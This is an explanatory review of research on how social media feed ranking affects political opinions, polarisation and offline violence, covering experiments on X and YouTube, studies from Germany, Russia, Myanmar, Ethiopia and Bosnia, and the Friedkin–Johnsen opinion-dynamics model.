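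The researchers recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to keep to it and return for a second survey about seven weeks later. 4,965 people completed that survey, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

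Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of both the chronological and the algorithmic feed either to keep their feed or to switch to the other. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from people who accept the default, so the researchers compared each group that switched only with the group that had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who had it switched on gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and took a more pro-Russian view of the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change people's views (0.02 standard deviations).

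| Feed before and during the experiment | Shares Republican priorities | Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative about Ukraine's president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, switched algorithm on | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, stayed | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, switched algorithm off | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, and so did people who had switched it off. Only those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout answered differently. This is what one would expect if the algorithm changes people's views fairly quickly and the change lasts.

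Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation, as measured by the gap on the feeling thermometer. On an index that combined this gap with party loyalty, the effects were −0.004 SD for switching it on and 0.002 SD for switching it off.

The effect on opinions seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the algorithm widened the gap in opinion between the parties even though it did not change how much they disliked each other. But the researchers caution that their sample was too small for reliable comparisons between such groups.

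### How followed accounts make the effect last

To explain their results, Gauthier and colleagues examined what the algorithm showed people and whom they then followed. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their chronological and algorithmic feeds, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of liberal posts increased much less, from 32.0% to 33.0%. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while that from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

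Users can follow activists whose posts they see in the algorithmic feed. Among the 2,387 participants whose follow lists the researchers could collect, people who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD) than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow more liberal accounts. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

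Those choices continue to affect what a person sees under either setting. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had not. So if people who had switched it on later went back to the chronological feed, they would still see much of what the algorithm had introduced.

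No participant switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm and back again. The people who switched the algorithm on and the people who switched it off were different users, with different histories on the platform. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, therefore overstates the result in reporting that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment makes this likely but did not test it.

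Differences between the two groups of users might also explain part of the asymmetry. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one. Too little data is a less likely explanation. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a reversal of 0.12 SD should have been easy to detect.

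### What a null result from switching off can show

Suppose that in 2018 a feed algorithm shows a woman several posts by an activist, and she follows him. Two years later, researchers give her a chronological feed for three months and compare her with a similar woman who keeps the ranked one. Both women have been reading the activist since 2018 and still see his posts. If he has changed both women's views, comparing them won't reveal that effect.

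Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook and Instagram. Finding that people's attitudes don't change after a few months without an algorithm doesn't rule out an effect from the years they spent with it. The explanation is still a guess for Facebook, because it comes from a different platform in a different year, and nobody has published an experiment that switches Facebook users from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

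But explaining how an effect could stay hidden is not evidence that it exists. When people on X switched the algorithm on, their opinions changed but their affective polarisation did not. In the Facebook deactivation experiment, any fall in affective polarisation was very small. The continued influence of followed accounts cannot explain that result, because leaving Facebook removes their posts as well as the ranking. Attributing a large part of the rise in affective polarisation in the US to ranking therefore requires assuming that the effect built up over years and does not fade within weeks.

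That assumption may be correct. The algorithmic feed is the default on X, so many people who started the experiment on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, and it could already have had any lasting effect on how they felt about the other party. Switching feeds is also a fairly weak way to change how much hostility people see. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, attacks on opponents were only somewhat rarer in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. Affective polarisation did shift in a short experiment in which other researchers moved hostile posts up or down X's feed.

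The rightward shift in opinions also depends on what X's algorithm promoted in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. An algorithm that promoted both sides' activists equally might push people in different directions, and the average change in opinion would then hide the effect.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Some people fear that YouTube's recommendations draw viewers into a filter bubble, with each video leading to others from the same side. It is hard to tell from viewing records whether people watch these videos because YouTube recommends them or because they already prefer them. To address this problem, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos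 and recommendations. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes three of these experiments. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they visited the site and saw a first video on the subject, which they could watch or skip. The site then repeatedly offered four more to choose from, until they had seen up to five videos. Some people got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides. Everyone chose freely among the recommendations, so the experiments kept the loop in which recommendations shape choices and choices shape the next recommendations.

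The slanted system was more one-sided than YouTube's own. It changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed on the site, but had little effect on their views about the policy. The researchers also found no substantial effect on affective polarisation.

This is useful evidence against the claim that a filter bubble quickly makes ordinary viewers more extreme, but much weaker evidence about regular use. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and they could not subscribe to a channel and see its new videos the next day. The experiment on X lasted seven weeks, and the algorithm's effect there seems to have lasted because people followed new accounts. Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out slower effects, or effects on a small number of especially susceptible people. They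 also warn that very small changes in attitude are hard to detect in an academic experiment, even with thousands of participants.

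## From hostility online to violence offline

Very few people who read hostile posts ever attack anyone. An experiment with a few thousand participants may include no future attackers, so it cannot show whether a feed causes violence. Researchers can instead ask participants whether they support political violence. Stray and colleagues did this and found no change, but approving of violence in a survey is very different from committing it.

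Records of real attacks are more useful, but they are hard to interpret. If anti-refugee posts and attacks on refugees both rise in the same week, the posts may have encouraged the attacks, the attacks may have prompted the posts, or a news story may have caused both. Economists have therefore looked for chance events that changed how much people used social media but had no other obvious connection with violence.

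### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents across 4,466 municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017. Two-thirds involved damage to refugee homes, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks.

The researchers counted how many posts mentioned refugees each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They also estimated what share of each municipality's population was active on that page. If Facebook spreads hostility, attacks should rise most where many people use the page and in weeks when many posts mention refugees, and they did. Between two cities whose use of the page differed as much as Bochum's and Hannover's, the gap in attacks was wider in a week with many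 refugee posts than in a week with few, by 35% of the average attack rate. The pattern held for arson, assault and property damage, but not for incidents at demonstrations.

The AfD's share of the vote did not explain the pattern, which also appeared when the researchers measured Facebook use by counting fans of Nutella's German page. But places with many Facebook users might still differ in some unmeasured way that makes them more violent in tense weeks. Müller and Schwarz therefore studied 313 severe local internet outages and eight nationwide Facebook outages. There were about 70% fewer attacks during the internet outages and 40% fewer in weeks with a Facebook outage. Attacks rose with the number of posts about refugees, except in municipalities without a working connection.

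The 70% figure deserves some scepticism because attacks were rare. At the average rate, one would expect only about two in 313 municipality-weeks, so the estimate depends on a handful of attacks that did not happen. The researchers also assigned fake outages at random 500 times, and the real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the fake ones. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the size of the effect is still unreliable. The Facebook outages covered far more attacks, but there were only eight such outages. Both percentages come from the 2019 draft. In the published paper, Müller and Schwarz (2021) also report that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports.

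An internet outage cuts people off from much more than Facebook, and it might delay reports of attacks. But outages had no larger effect in areas with more general internet use, and the results held for attacks reported by the police or parliament. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), which is that attackers may have chosen days when more xenophobic content was online. Facebook would then affect when attacks happened but not how many there were.

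Evidence from a German law makes it less likely that online hostility affects only the timing of attacks. In 2017 Germany's parliament passed a law threatening platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete obviously unlawful posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. If attackers had only been changing their dates, hate crimes would not have fallen in this way.

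Violence can also spread between towns through online contacts. Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís (2026), in *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes*, studied Monday marches by PEGIDA, a German anti-Islam movement. Organisers usually announced the marches weeks ahead, so they could not choose dates based on the weather. Pleasant weather brought bigger crowds and more media attention, and raised the chance of a hate crime in the days after the march by 8.6 percentage points. Lone extremists with previous offences committed most of the extra crimes.

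Hate crimes also rose in towns without a march if their Twitter users had earlier retweeted posts about PEGIDA from the town that held one. Neither general Twitter connections to that town nor being near it made a clear difference. The retweets may partly reflect friendships or shared views that existed offline, so Twitter may not have spread the effect by itself. Still, the pattern fits Müller and Schwarz's view that social media can pass hatred on to people who are already receptive, rather than create it out of nothing.

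### VK and hate crime in Russian cities

The German outages lasted days or weeks. Bursztyn and colleagues studied what happens over years as a social network takes hold in a city. They looked at VK (VKontakte), which resembles Facebook and dominates the Russian market.

Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home then joined, which gave some cities a head start that lasted for years. The researchers used the number of Durov's fellow students from each city to predict how many VK users the city had in 2011. Some cities might send more students to Saint Petersburg because their residents are richer or keener on technology, so the researchers also accounted for how many students each city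 had sent a few years earlier and later. The numbers of earlier and later students did not predict the spread of VK.

They then compared predicted VK use with violent hate crimes in 625 cities from 2007 to 2015, using records from SOVA, an independent Russian organisation. They measured how nationalist each city already was by its 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party. In the city where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users meant 21.7% more victims of hate crime, while the effect was close to zero where the party had done worst. They found no consistent effect for the average city, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

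The effect was strongest for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who already wanted to commit violence find each other. But it also appeared for ethnic hate crimes by a single attacker, so coordination is probably not the whole explanation. VK may also have made more people xenophobic. To test this, the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018, using a method that hides individual answers. Participants saw a list of harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. For half of them, the list also included "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". The difference between the two groups' average counts implies that about 38% agreed with that statement, compared with 33% who admitted it when asked directly.

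According to the estimates, 10% more VK users raised the hidden share by 9.5 percentage points. This is implausibly large, because doubling the number of users would then add about 66 points and push the share in a typical city above 100%. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, especially since the student numbers predict VK use only moderately well (they score 16 on a test of strength, below the usual threshold of 23).

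The hate crime records may also be biased. SOVA is more likely to hear of an attack if people discuss it on VK, so cities with more users could seem more violent than they are. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that this bias should matter most in small cities with few newspapers, but their estimates grew when they left small cities out. Nor did the effect grow over time as VK spread. These checks make the bias a less likely explanation but can't rule it out.

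Even if the estimates are right, they concern access to a social network, not the way it ranks posts. People can find others who share their hatred and persuade each other even in a group with a purely chronological feed.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The best-known claims about social media and violence concern Myanmar. In 2016 and 2017 its army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove out nearly a million. Internet use had grown from 0.25% of the population in 2010 to over a quarter in 2016. About 95% of internet users were on Facebook, where hate speech against the Rohingya spread widely. United Nations investigators said Facebook had played a "determining role" in the violence but acknowledged that they did not fully understand how (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025, *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*).

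On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court also held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts. Amos's *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (2026) adds that the military itself had spread hate speech. The Gambia brought the case against Myanmar as a state, so the ruling does not decide whether Meta bears any responsibility. Because the hate speech went back decades, much of it also came before Facebook.

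Samet and colleagues doubt that Facebook was the main source of intolerance in Myanmar. In 2018 they asked 4,280 people across the country whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of another ethnicity or religion. Facebook users were less intolerant than non-users, and frequent users were no more intolerant than less frequent ones. But users were also younger, more urban and better educated, and might have been even more tolerant without Facebook, so the survey can't show how Facebook affected them.

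The researchers' point about who did the killing is more persuasive. Soldiers carried out most of the violence, and the army had run similar campaigns in 1978 and 1991–92, long before Facebook existed. An army can order its soldiers to attack without the help of a feed algorithm, although online propaganda may make the public readier to accept what they do. *When Facebook Is the Internet* compares parts of Myanmar with different mobile phone coverage and finds no general link between access to social media and ethnic conflict, but it does find suggestive evidence of one in the Rohingya crisis.

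In Ethiopia, the main allegation concerns the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the rebels. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged readers to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead, as Gathimba (2026) describes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*.

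His son Abrham Meareg, the legal adviser Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, alleging that its algorithms had amplified hateful posts. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. The High Court disagreed, because moderators were reviewing Facebook content in Nairobi when the case began. Nearly four years later, the truce that had ended the war had collapsed, and Meta and the petitioners were still arguing about evidence. The court set a hearing for 12 November 2026 on Meta's objections to new material the petitioners want to add.

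Unlike statistics on hate crime, a case like this can show a particular threat against a named person, followed by his murder. To show that ranking contributed, the petitioners would also need evidence of how the posts reached people, such as Meta's records of who saw them and whether the algorithm had recommended them. The killers might have seen the posts because they followed the accounts that published them, or heard the accusations elsewhere. No single case can show how often posts lead to violence, because nobody collects the cases in which similar posts were not followed by violence.

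Even so, Facebook may matter more in Ethiopia than in countries with a freer press. In 2021 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its decisions, cited experts who said that Ethiopian media barely covered the areas affected by the conflict and that people used Facebook to share news about those areas. Readers who saw a false accusation on Facebook had few other places to check it.

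### When Bosnians left Facebook

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers expected people to feel warmer towards other ethnic groups after leaving Facebook. They randomly assigned 556 Facebook users who followed at least one news or political page either to deactivate their accounts or to keep them active. The deactivation lasted from 7 to 14 July 2019, the week in which Bosnia commemorates the Srebrenica genocide and people argue most about the war.

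Those who left Facebook ended the week with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The difference came mainly from people living where almost everyone belonged to the same group. In such a town, Facebook may be one of the few places where a Serb comes across Bosniaks as individuals, or sees friends post something kinder than nationalist politicians' speeches. Leaving Facebook ends that contact, while the local talk about the war goes on. Someone in a mixed town who leaves Facebook still meets neighbours and colleagues from other groups.

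This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked at ethnic mix only after their main result surprised them. They later repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is also ethnically divided. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) reports no overall effect, but among the participants from 2021, the effect of leaving Facebook depended on how mixed their offline networks were, as in Bosnia. In France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports essentially no effect of leaving Facebook on people's feelings towards citizens of North African and other African backgrounds.

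The Bosnian result is therefore weak evidence that Facebook generally improves ethnic relations, but a good reason not to assume that less social media always means less hostility. It also provides little evidence about violence, because a platform could make most users slightly friendlier towards another group while helping a few extremists organise attacks on it.

### Emergency changes to ranking

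During elections or unrest, platforms sometimes temporarily change how they rank posts instead of shutting down or waiting for moderators to review each post. Suppose a platform normally down-ranks a post when its software is 90% sure that the post is hateful. In an emergency, its engineers could lower that threshold to 60%. The system would then catch more incitement, but also more angry posts that break no rule.

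The best-documented example is Meta's emergency measures around the 2020 US election. Bagchi and colleagues estimated changes in the news people saw during that period, but there is no comparable estimate of how such measures affect violence. It would be hard to produce one from ordinary records. Companies act when they expect trouble, so violence could be higher in weeks with emergency measures even if the measures prevented some of it. A fairer test would be for companies to introduce the measures at different times in similar regions and publish the dates.

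The German outages give some reason to think that temporary measures could help, since the link between Facebook and attacks was strongest in heated weeks. But an outage removes everything, whereas changing the ranking only makes some posts less visible. Changing the ranking also leaves other media untouched. Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís found that newspaper reports of PEGIDA marches were followed by slightly more hate crimes in towns without a march, while reports of counter-protests were followed by slightly fewer.

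Down-ranking is also a poor response to a post that names a target, because people who look for the post can still find it. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its engagement metrics. Nearly a year before the Tigray war, the UN's expert on freedom of expression urged platforms to set up channels for Ethiopian groups to report dangerous posts quickly. Facebook had local partners who reported posts, but some said it responded complacently, and one recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". The company had three weeks to act in Meareg Amare's case.

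Temporary measures would probably do less to reduce the kind of harm found in Russia, where VK seems to have brought violent people together over several years. Hiding some posts for two weeks would not separate people who already know each other.

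## A mathematical model of how opinions settle on a network

The feed experiments changed only some users' feeds, so they cannot show what would happen if a platform altered the connections between all its users at once. Computer scientists explore that question with mathematical models in which people on a network influence each other's opinions. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, survey more than a dozen of these models. Research on lowering polarisation and disagreement relies heavily on one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

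### Averaging with an opinion that never changes

The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives each person two opinions on an issue, each represented by a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0 might mean complete opposition to a new tax and 1 complete support. The *inner opinion*, s, is the view the person would hold without social influence, and it stays fixed. The *expressed opinion*, z, is the view the person voices, and it shifts in response to what others voice. Each link between two people has a weight, w, which is larger if they interact more.

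In every round, each person averages their own inner opinion, which counts once, with their neighbours' expressed opinions, which count according to the weights of the links:

new z = (s + sum of w × neighbour's z) ÷ (1 + sum of w)

In an older model by Morris DeGroot, people have no inner opinions, and everyone in a connected network eventually agrees. Adding inner opinions allows disagreement to last.

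*Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) illustrates the model with three people, here called Anna, Ben and Carla. Anna and Ben each have an inner opinion of 0, and Carla has an inner opinion of 1. A platform can recommend one link, with a weight of 1. If it links Anna and Ben, no opinions change, because Anna and Ben already agree and Carla has no links.

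If it links Anna and Carla instead, both voice 1/2 in the first round. But Anna's inner opinion is still 0 and Carla's is still 1, so in the next round they move apart to 1/4 and 3/4, and then back to 3/8 and 5/8. The swings get smaller until Anna settles at 1/3 and Carla at 2/3. Another round would change nothing, since the average of 0 and 2/3 is 1/3 and the average of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3. Ben stays at 0.

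There is a quicker way to find this resting point. Rearranging the averaging rule shows that, once opinions have settled, every person satisfies

z + sum of w × (z − neighbour's z) = s

For Anna, this is 1/3 + (1/3 − 2/3) = 0. The middle term is the total gap between a person and their neighbours. Mathematicians calculate it for everyone at once with a table of numbers called the *Laplacian*, L, which has a row and a column for each person. Each diagonal entry is a person's total link weight. The entry where one person's row meets another person's column is minus the weight of the link between them. Anna is linked only to Carla, so her row is 1, 0, −1. Multiplying L by the list of expressed opinions gives everyone's total gap.

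If s and z now stand for the whole lists of opinions, and I for the table that leaves a list unchanged, the condition becomes (I + L)z = s. Solving for z gives the equilibrium:

z = (I + L)⁻¹ s

The inverse always exists, so any network with any set of inner opinions has exactly one resting point.

### Adding polarisation and disagreement together

Opinion polarisation, P, is the sum of the squared differences between each person's expressed opinion and the average expressed opinion. Disagreement, D, is the sum, over all links, of the link's weight times the squared difference between the two linked people's expressed opinions. In the example, the average is 1/3 whichever link the platform recommends.

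| | Anna linked to Ben | Anna linked to Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed opinions | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| Polarisation (P) | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Disagreement (D) | 0 | 1/9 |
| P + D | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Linking the two who agree creates no disagreement but leaves polarisation unchanged. Linking Anna and Carla cuts polarisation by two thirds but creates a little disagreement. Because of this trade-off, Musco and colleagues proposed judging a network by the polarisation–disagreement index, which is the sum of the two measures.

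The index has a simple formula. First subtract the average from every opinion, so that s and z become distances from it. The inner and expressed opinions have the same average, because a link pulls its two ends equally hard in opposite directions, so (I + L)z = s still holds. Write z′z for the result of multiplying each entry of z by itself and adding up. This is P. Disagreement is z′Lz, because a link of weight w between people at a and b contributes a × w(a − b) + b × w(b − a), which equals w(a − b)². Therefore

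P + D = z′z + z′Lz = z′(I + L)z = z′s = s′(I + L)⁻¹ s

For Anna, Ben and Carla, the values of s are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, and the values of z are 0, −1/3 and 1/3. Multiplying each person's s by their z gives 0, 1/9 and 2/9, which add up to 1/3, as in the table. The formula uses only the links and the inner opinions, which makes it practical to search for links that lower the index.

A second identity states that P, plus twice D, plus the sum of the squared gaps between what people think and what they voice, always equals the spread of the inner opinions, whatever the links. With Anna linked to Carla, each of the three parts is 2/9 and the total is 2/3. Polarisation can therefore never exceed that spread, and it is lower only when people disagree with their neighbours or voice something other than their inner opinion. Anna still opposes the tax outright but now voices milder opposition, and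 the model does not distinguish whether a friend has persuaded her or she is trying not to annoy that friend. None of these quantities measures how much people dislike each other.

Another difficulty with measuring polarisation as the spread of opinions is that this spread shrinks over time in DeGroot's model, although many people believe that society is becoming more polarised. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) suggests keeping the model and instead measuring how far opinions form separate groups. Earlier evidence suggests that such measures are closer to what people perceive as polarisation.

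### A platform that tries to keep disagreement low

In *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, Chitra and Musco (2019) used the model to test the theory that platforms create filter bubbles. They assumed that people engage more with content they agree with, so a platform run to increase engagement will try to reduce disagreement. Their simulated platform does this by changing the weights of links, much as a feed algorithm might show a user more posts from one friend and fewer from another.

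The simulation alternates between two steps. First, users' expressed opinions settle at the equilibrium for the current network. The platform then chooses the weights that would give the least disagreement if those opinions stayed fixed. With the new weights, users hear more from people like themselves, so their opinions settle at a new equilibrium and the platform adjusts the weights again. The steps repeat until neither the opinions nor the weights change.

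Left unconstrained, the platform would cut every link, since people with no neighbours can't disagree with them. Chitra and Musco therefore imposed two limits. Each person's total link weight had to stay the same, because a company would not want people to use its site less. The overall change to the weights also had to stay below a fraction, ε, of their original size. (They measured both sizes by squaring the numbers, adding them up and taking the square root.)

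Chitra and Musco ran the simulation on two real networks. One had 548 Twitter users debating the 2013 Delhi assembly election, with 3,638 links between people who had interacted. The other had 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum, with 8,969 links between those who had also posted in at least two of the same other forums. According to their summary, changing 40% of the total link weight increased polarisation by a factor of more than 40. At ε = 0.5, it rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and 700-fold on the Reddit one. On the Reddit network, disagreement, which the platform was trying to reduce, also rose whenever ε was below 0.7, because users' opinions moved apart faster than the platform could separate the users.

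These are simulations on real networks, and nobody observed any user changing an opinion. Chitra and Musco describe the changes to the network as relatively small, but many users would surely notice if 40% of the interaction in their feeds shifted to different people.

### Fragile consensus

Such large increases are possible because polarisation in these networks starts close to zero. Chitra and Musco call this *fragile consensus*, and an example with two equal camps shows how it works. On a scale from −1 to 1, suppose everyone in one camp has an inner opinion of 1, everyone in the other has −1, and each person has k links of weight 1 to the other camp. One camp settles at z and the other at −z. Links within a camp have no effect, because they join people who voice the same opinion. Each link across the divide joins opinions that differ by 2z, so z + 2kz = 1, and z = 1/(1 + 2k).

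| Links to the other camp, per person | Expressed opinions | Polarisation, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.09 and −0.09 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.2% |

Cutting the links between the two camps from ten per person to one multiplies polarisation by 49. Chitra and Musco prove that large random networks with two camps behave in much the same way. The number of links within each camp makes almost no difference, which they find surprising because one might expect people surrounded by allies to be more polarised.

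The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust the large multiples. In the table, people whose inner opinions are at opposite extremes voice almost identical opinions once each has ten contacts in the other camp. Few people who have argued about politics with friends would find this realistic. It happens because the model gives a person's inner opinion only as much weight as one neighbour's opinion. If the inner opinion had ten times that weight, cutting the cross-camp links from ten to one would multiply polarisation by about 6 instead of 49. The Reddit users had 32 links each on average, so if every link had a weight of 1, a typical user's inner opinion would make up only about 3% of what they voiced.

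The inner opinions in the simulation are also doubtful. Chitra and Musco had only people's posts, so they used software to score the sentiment of each post and treated a user's average score as their expressed opinion. They then worked backwards from the equilibrium formula to get the inner opinion, which they call a rough estimate. This calculation takes the user's expressed opinion and adds its differences from those of all their neighbours. Someone with 32 links whose posts score just 0.1 above each neighbour's would get an inner opinion 3.2 points above their expressed one. That is beyond the scale's maximum of 1, so the researchers would reduce it to 1. Small errors in the sentiment scores could therefore make moderate users look like extremists who express moderate opinions only because of their neighbours.

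### A penalty for concentrated changes

Chitra and Musco found that a small change to the platform's goal, adding a penalty based on the sum of the squared link weights, prevented nearly all the increase. If a user has 10 units of weight to divide among ten friends, an even split gives a sum of squares of 10, while splitting it equally between two friends gives 50. The penalty therefore encourages the platform to change many links slightly instead of a few drastically. With the penalty, polarisation rose by at most 4%, however much freedom the platform had to alter the network, and disagreement rose by at most 5%.

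The paper presents the 5% rise in disagreement as a minor drawback for the platform. But the platform was trying to lower disagreement, so if there is any rise, it would have done better to leave the network alone. A company would need some other reason to adopt the penalty, such as wanting less polarisation for its own sake.

Real platforms may not share the goal that Chitra and Musco gave their simulated one. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found no sign that ranking hid the other side's posts, and a platform whose ranking rewards angry replies can profit from disagreement. The simulation is better evidence of what could happen on a platform that shielded people from their opponents than of what engagement-based ranking does now.

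Polarisation can also rise in the model without a platform that seeks agreement. In *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2021) let the links change. At each step people dropped about a tenth of their links, most often those to the people they disagreed with most, and the platform replaced them by recommending friends of friends. Together these two rules split the network into like-minded clusters. Polarisation stayed low when either the dropping or the recommending was random.

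Permanent links, such as those to relatives and colleagues, limited the effect considerably, even when they were only a small share of all links. Bhalla and colleagues showed that their model's networks come to resemble real ones, for instance in how many contacts people have. The resemblance supports their account of how links form, but it is not evidence about how opinions change, because they assigned the inner opinions at random.

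### Tests of the model on people

The model has better experimental support than most of its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo that it is the only one tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. In one large experiment, reported in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (2016), Friedkin, Jia and Bullo put students into 30 groups of four and gave each group 15 dilemmas to discuss. For each dilemma, the students had to judge how confident of success a person should be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. They privately wrote down an answer from 0 to 100, discussed the question for a median of 11 minutes, and gave a final answer. Each student then divided 100 points between themselves and the others to show how much each person had influenced them.

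In this version of the model, people can differ in how strongly they hold to their first opinion. The researchers put the starting answers and the influence points into the formula without adjusting anything to improve the fit. Across 1,800 final answers, the correlation between predicted and actual opinions was 0.87. The correlation was 0.81 for the change in opinion, which is harder to predict because many people barely change theirs.

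These are strong results, but the students reported who had influenced them only after the discussion. Someone who has just moved towards a classmate's answer may for that reason name the classmate as an influence, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. In the simulations of Reddit and Twitter, the researchers instead inferred influence from who had interacted with whom or posted in the same forums, and gave everyone's inner opinion the same weight. The success of the student experiments therefore doesn't carry over to the simulations.

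The settings in which the model was tested also differ greatly from social media. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, describe the model as one of the few that researchers have validated on small and medium-sized groups, and *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (2026) still describes its validation the same way. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) adds that the tests took place offline, where people talk directly. Online, people mostly see their contacts' opinions through public posts, comments and shares.

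Some researchers doubt the averaging rule. When people average, a more distant opinion shifts them further, so in DeGroot's model one person could move everyone else to any extreme by taking a extreme enough position. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, propose that people instead move to the median of the opinions around them, which a single extremist can hardly shift.

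They tested this on data from online experiments in which groups of six anonymous people estimated, for example, the number of dots in a picture, saw each other's answers and could then revise their own. The median rule's typical error was 46% smaller than the averaging rule's in the dot task, and 50% smaller when people judged how much of an image was a certain colour. It also did better when the researchers allowed for people's attachment to their first answers, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model does. But people estimating dots have good reason to dismiss a wild answer as a mistake, and they may treat an unusual political opinion differently. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports another experiment, in which 89 Dutch students moved further towards someone's opinion the more it differed from their own, as averaging predicts. Other models assume that contact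 with a very different opinion can drive people further apart, which neither averaging nor the median allows.

Evidence from online platforms is scarce and discouraging. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) includes a simulation, based on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, of how retweets and follower numbers grow together, but its results agreed poorly with the real data. This is only weak evidence against the model, because retweets and follows are not opinions and the researchers had to add their own assumptions about how one leads to the other. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that large behavioural datasets can give indirect or biased information about what people think.

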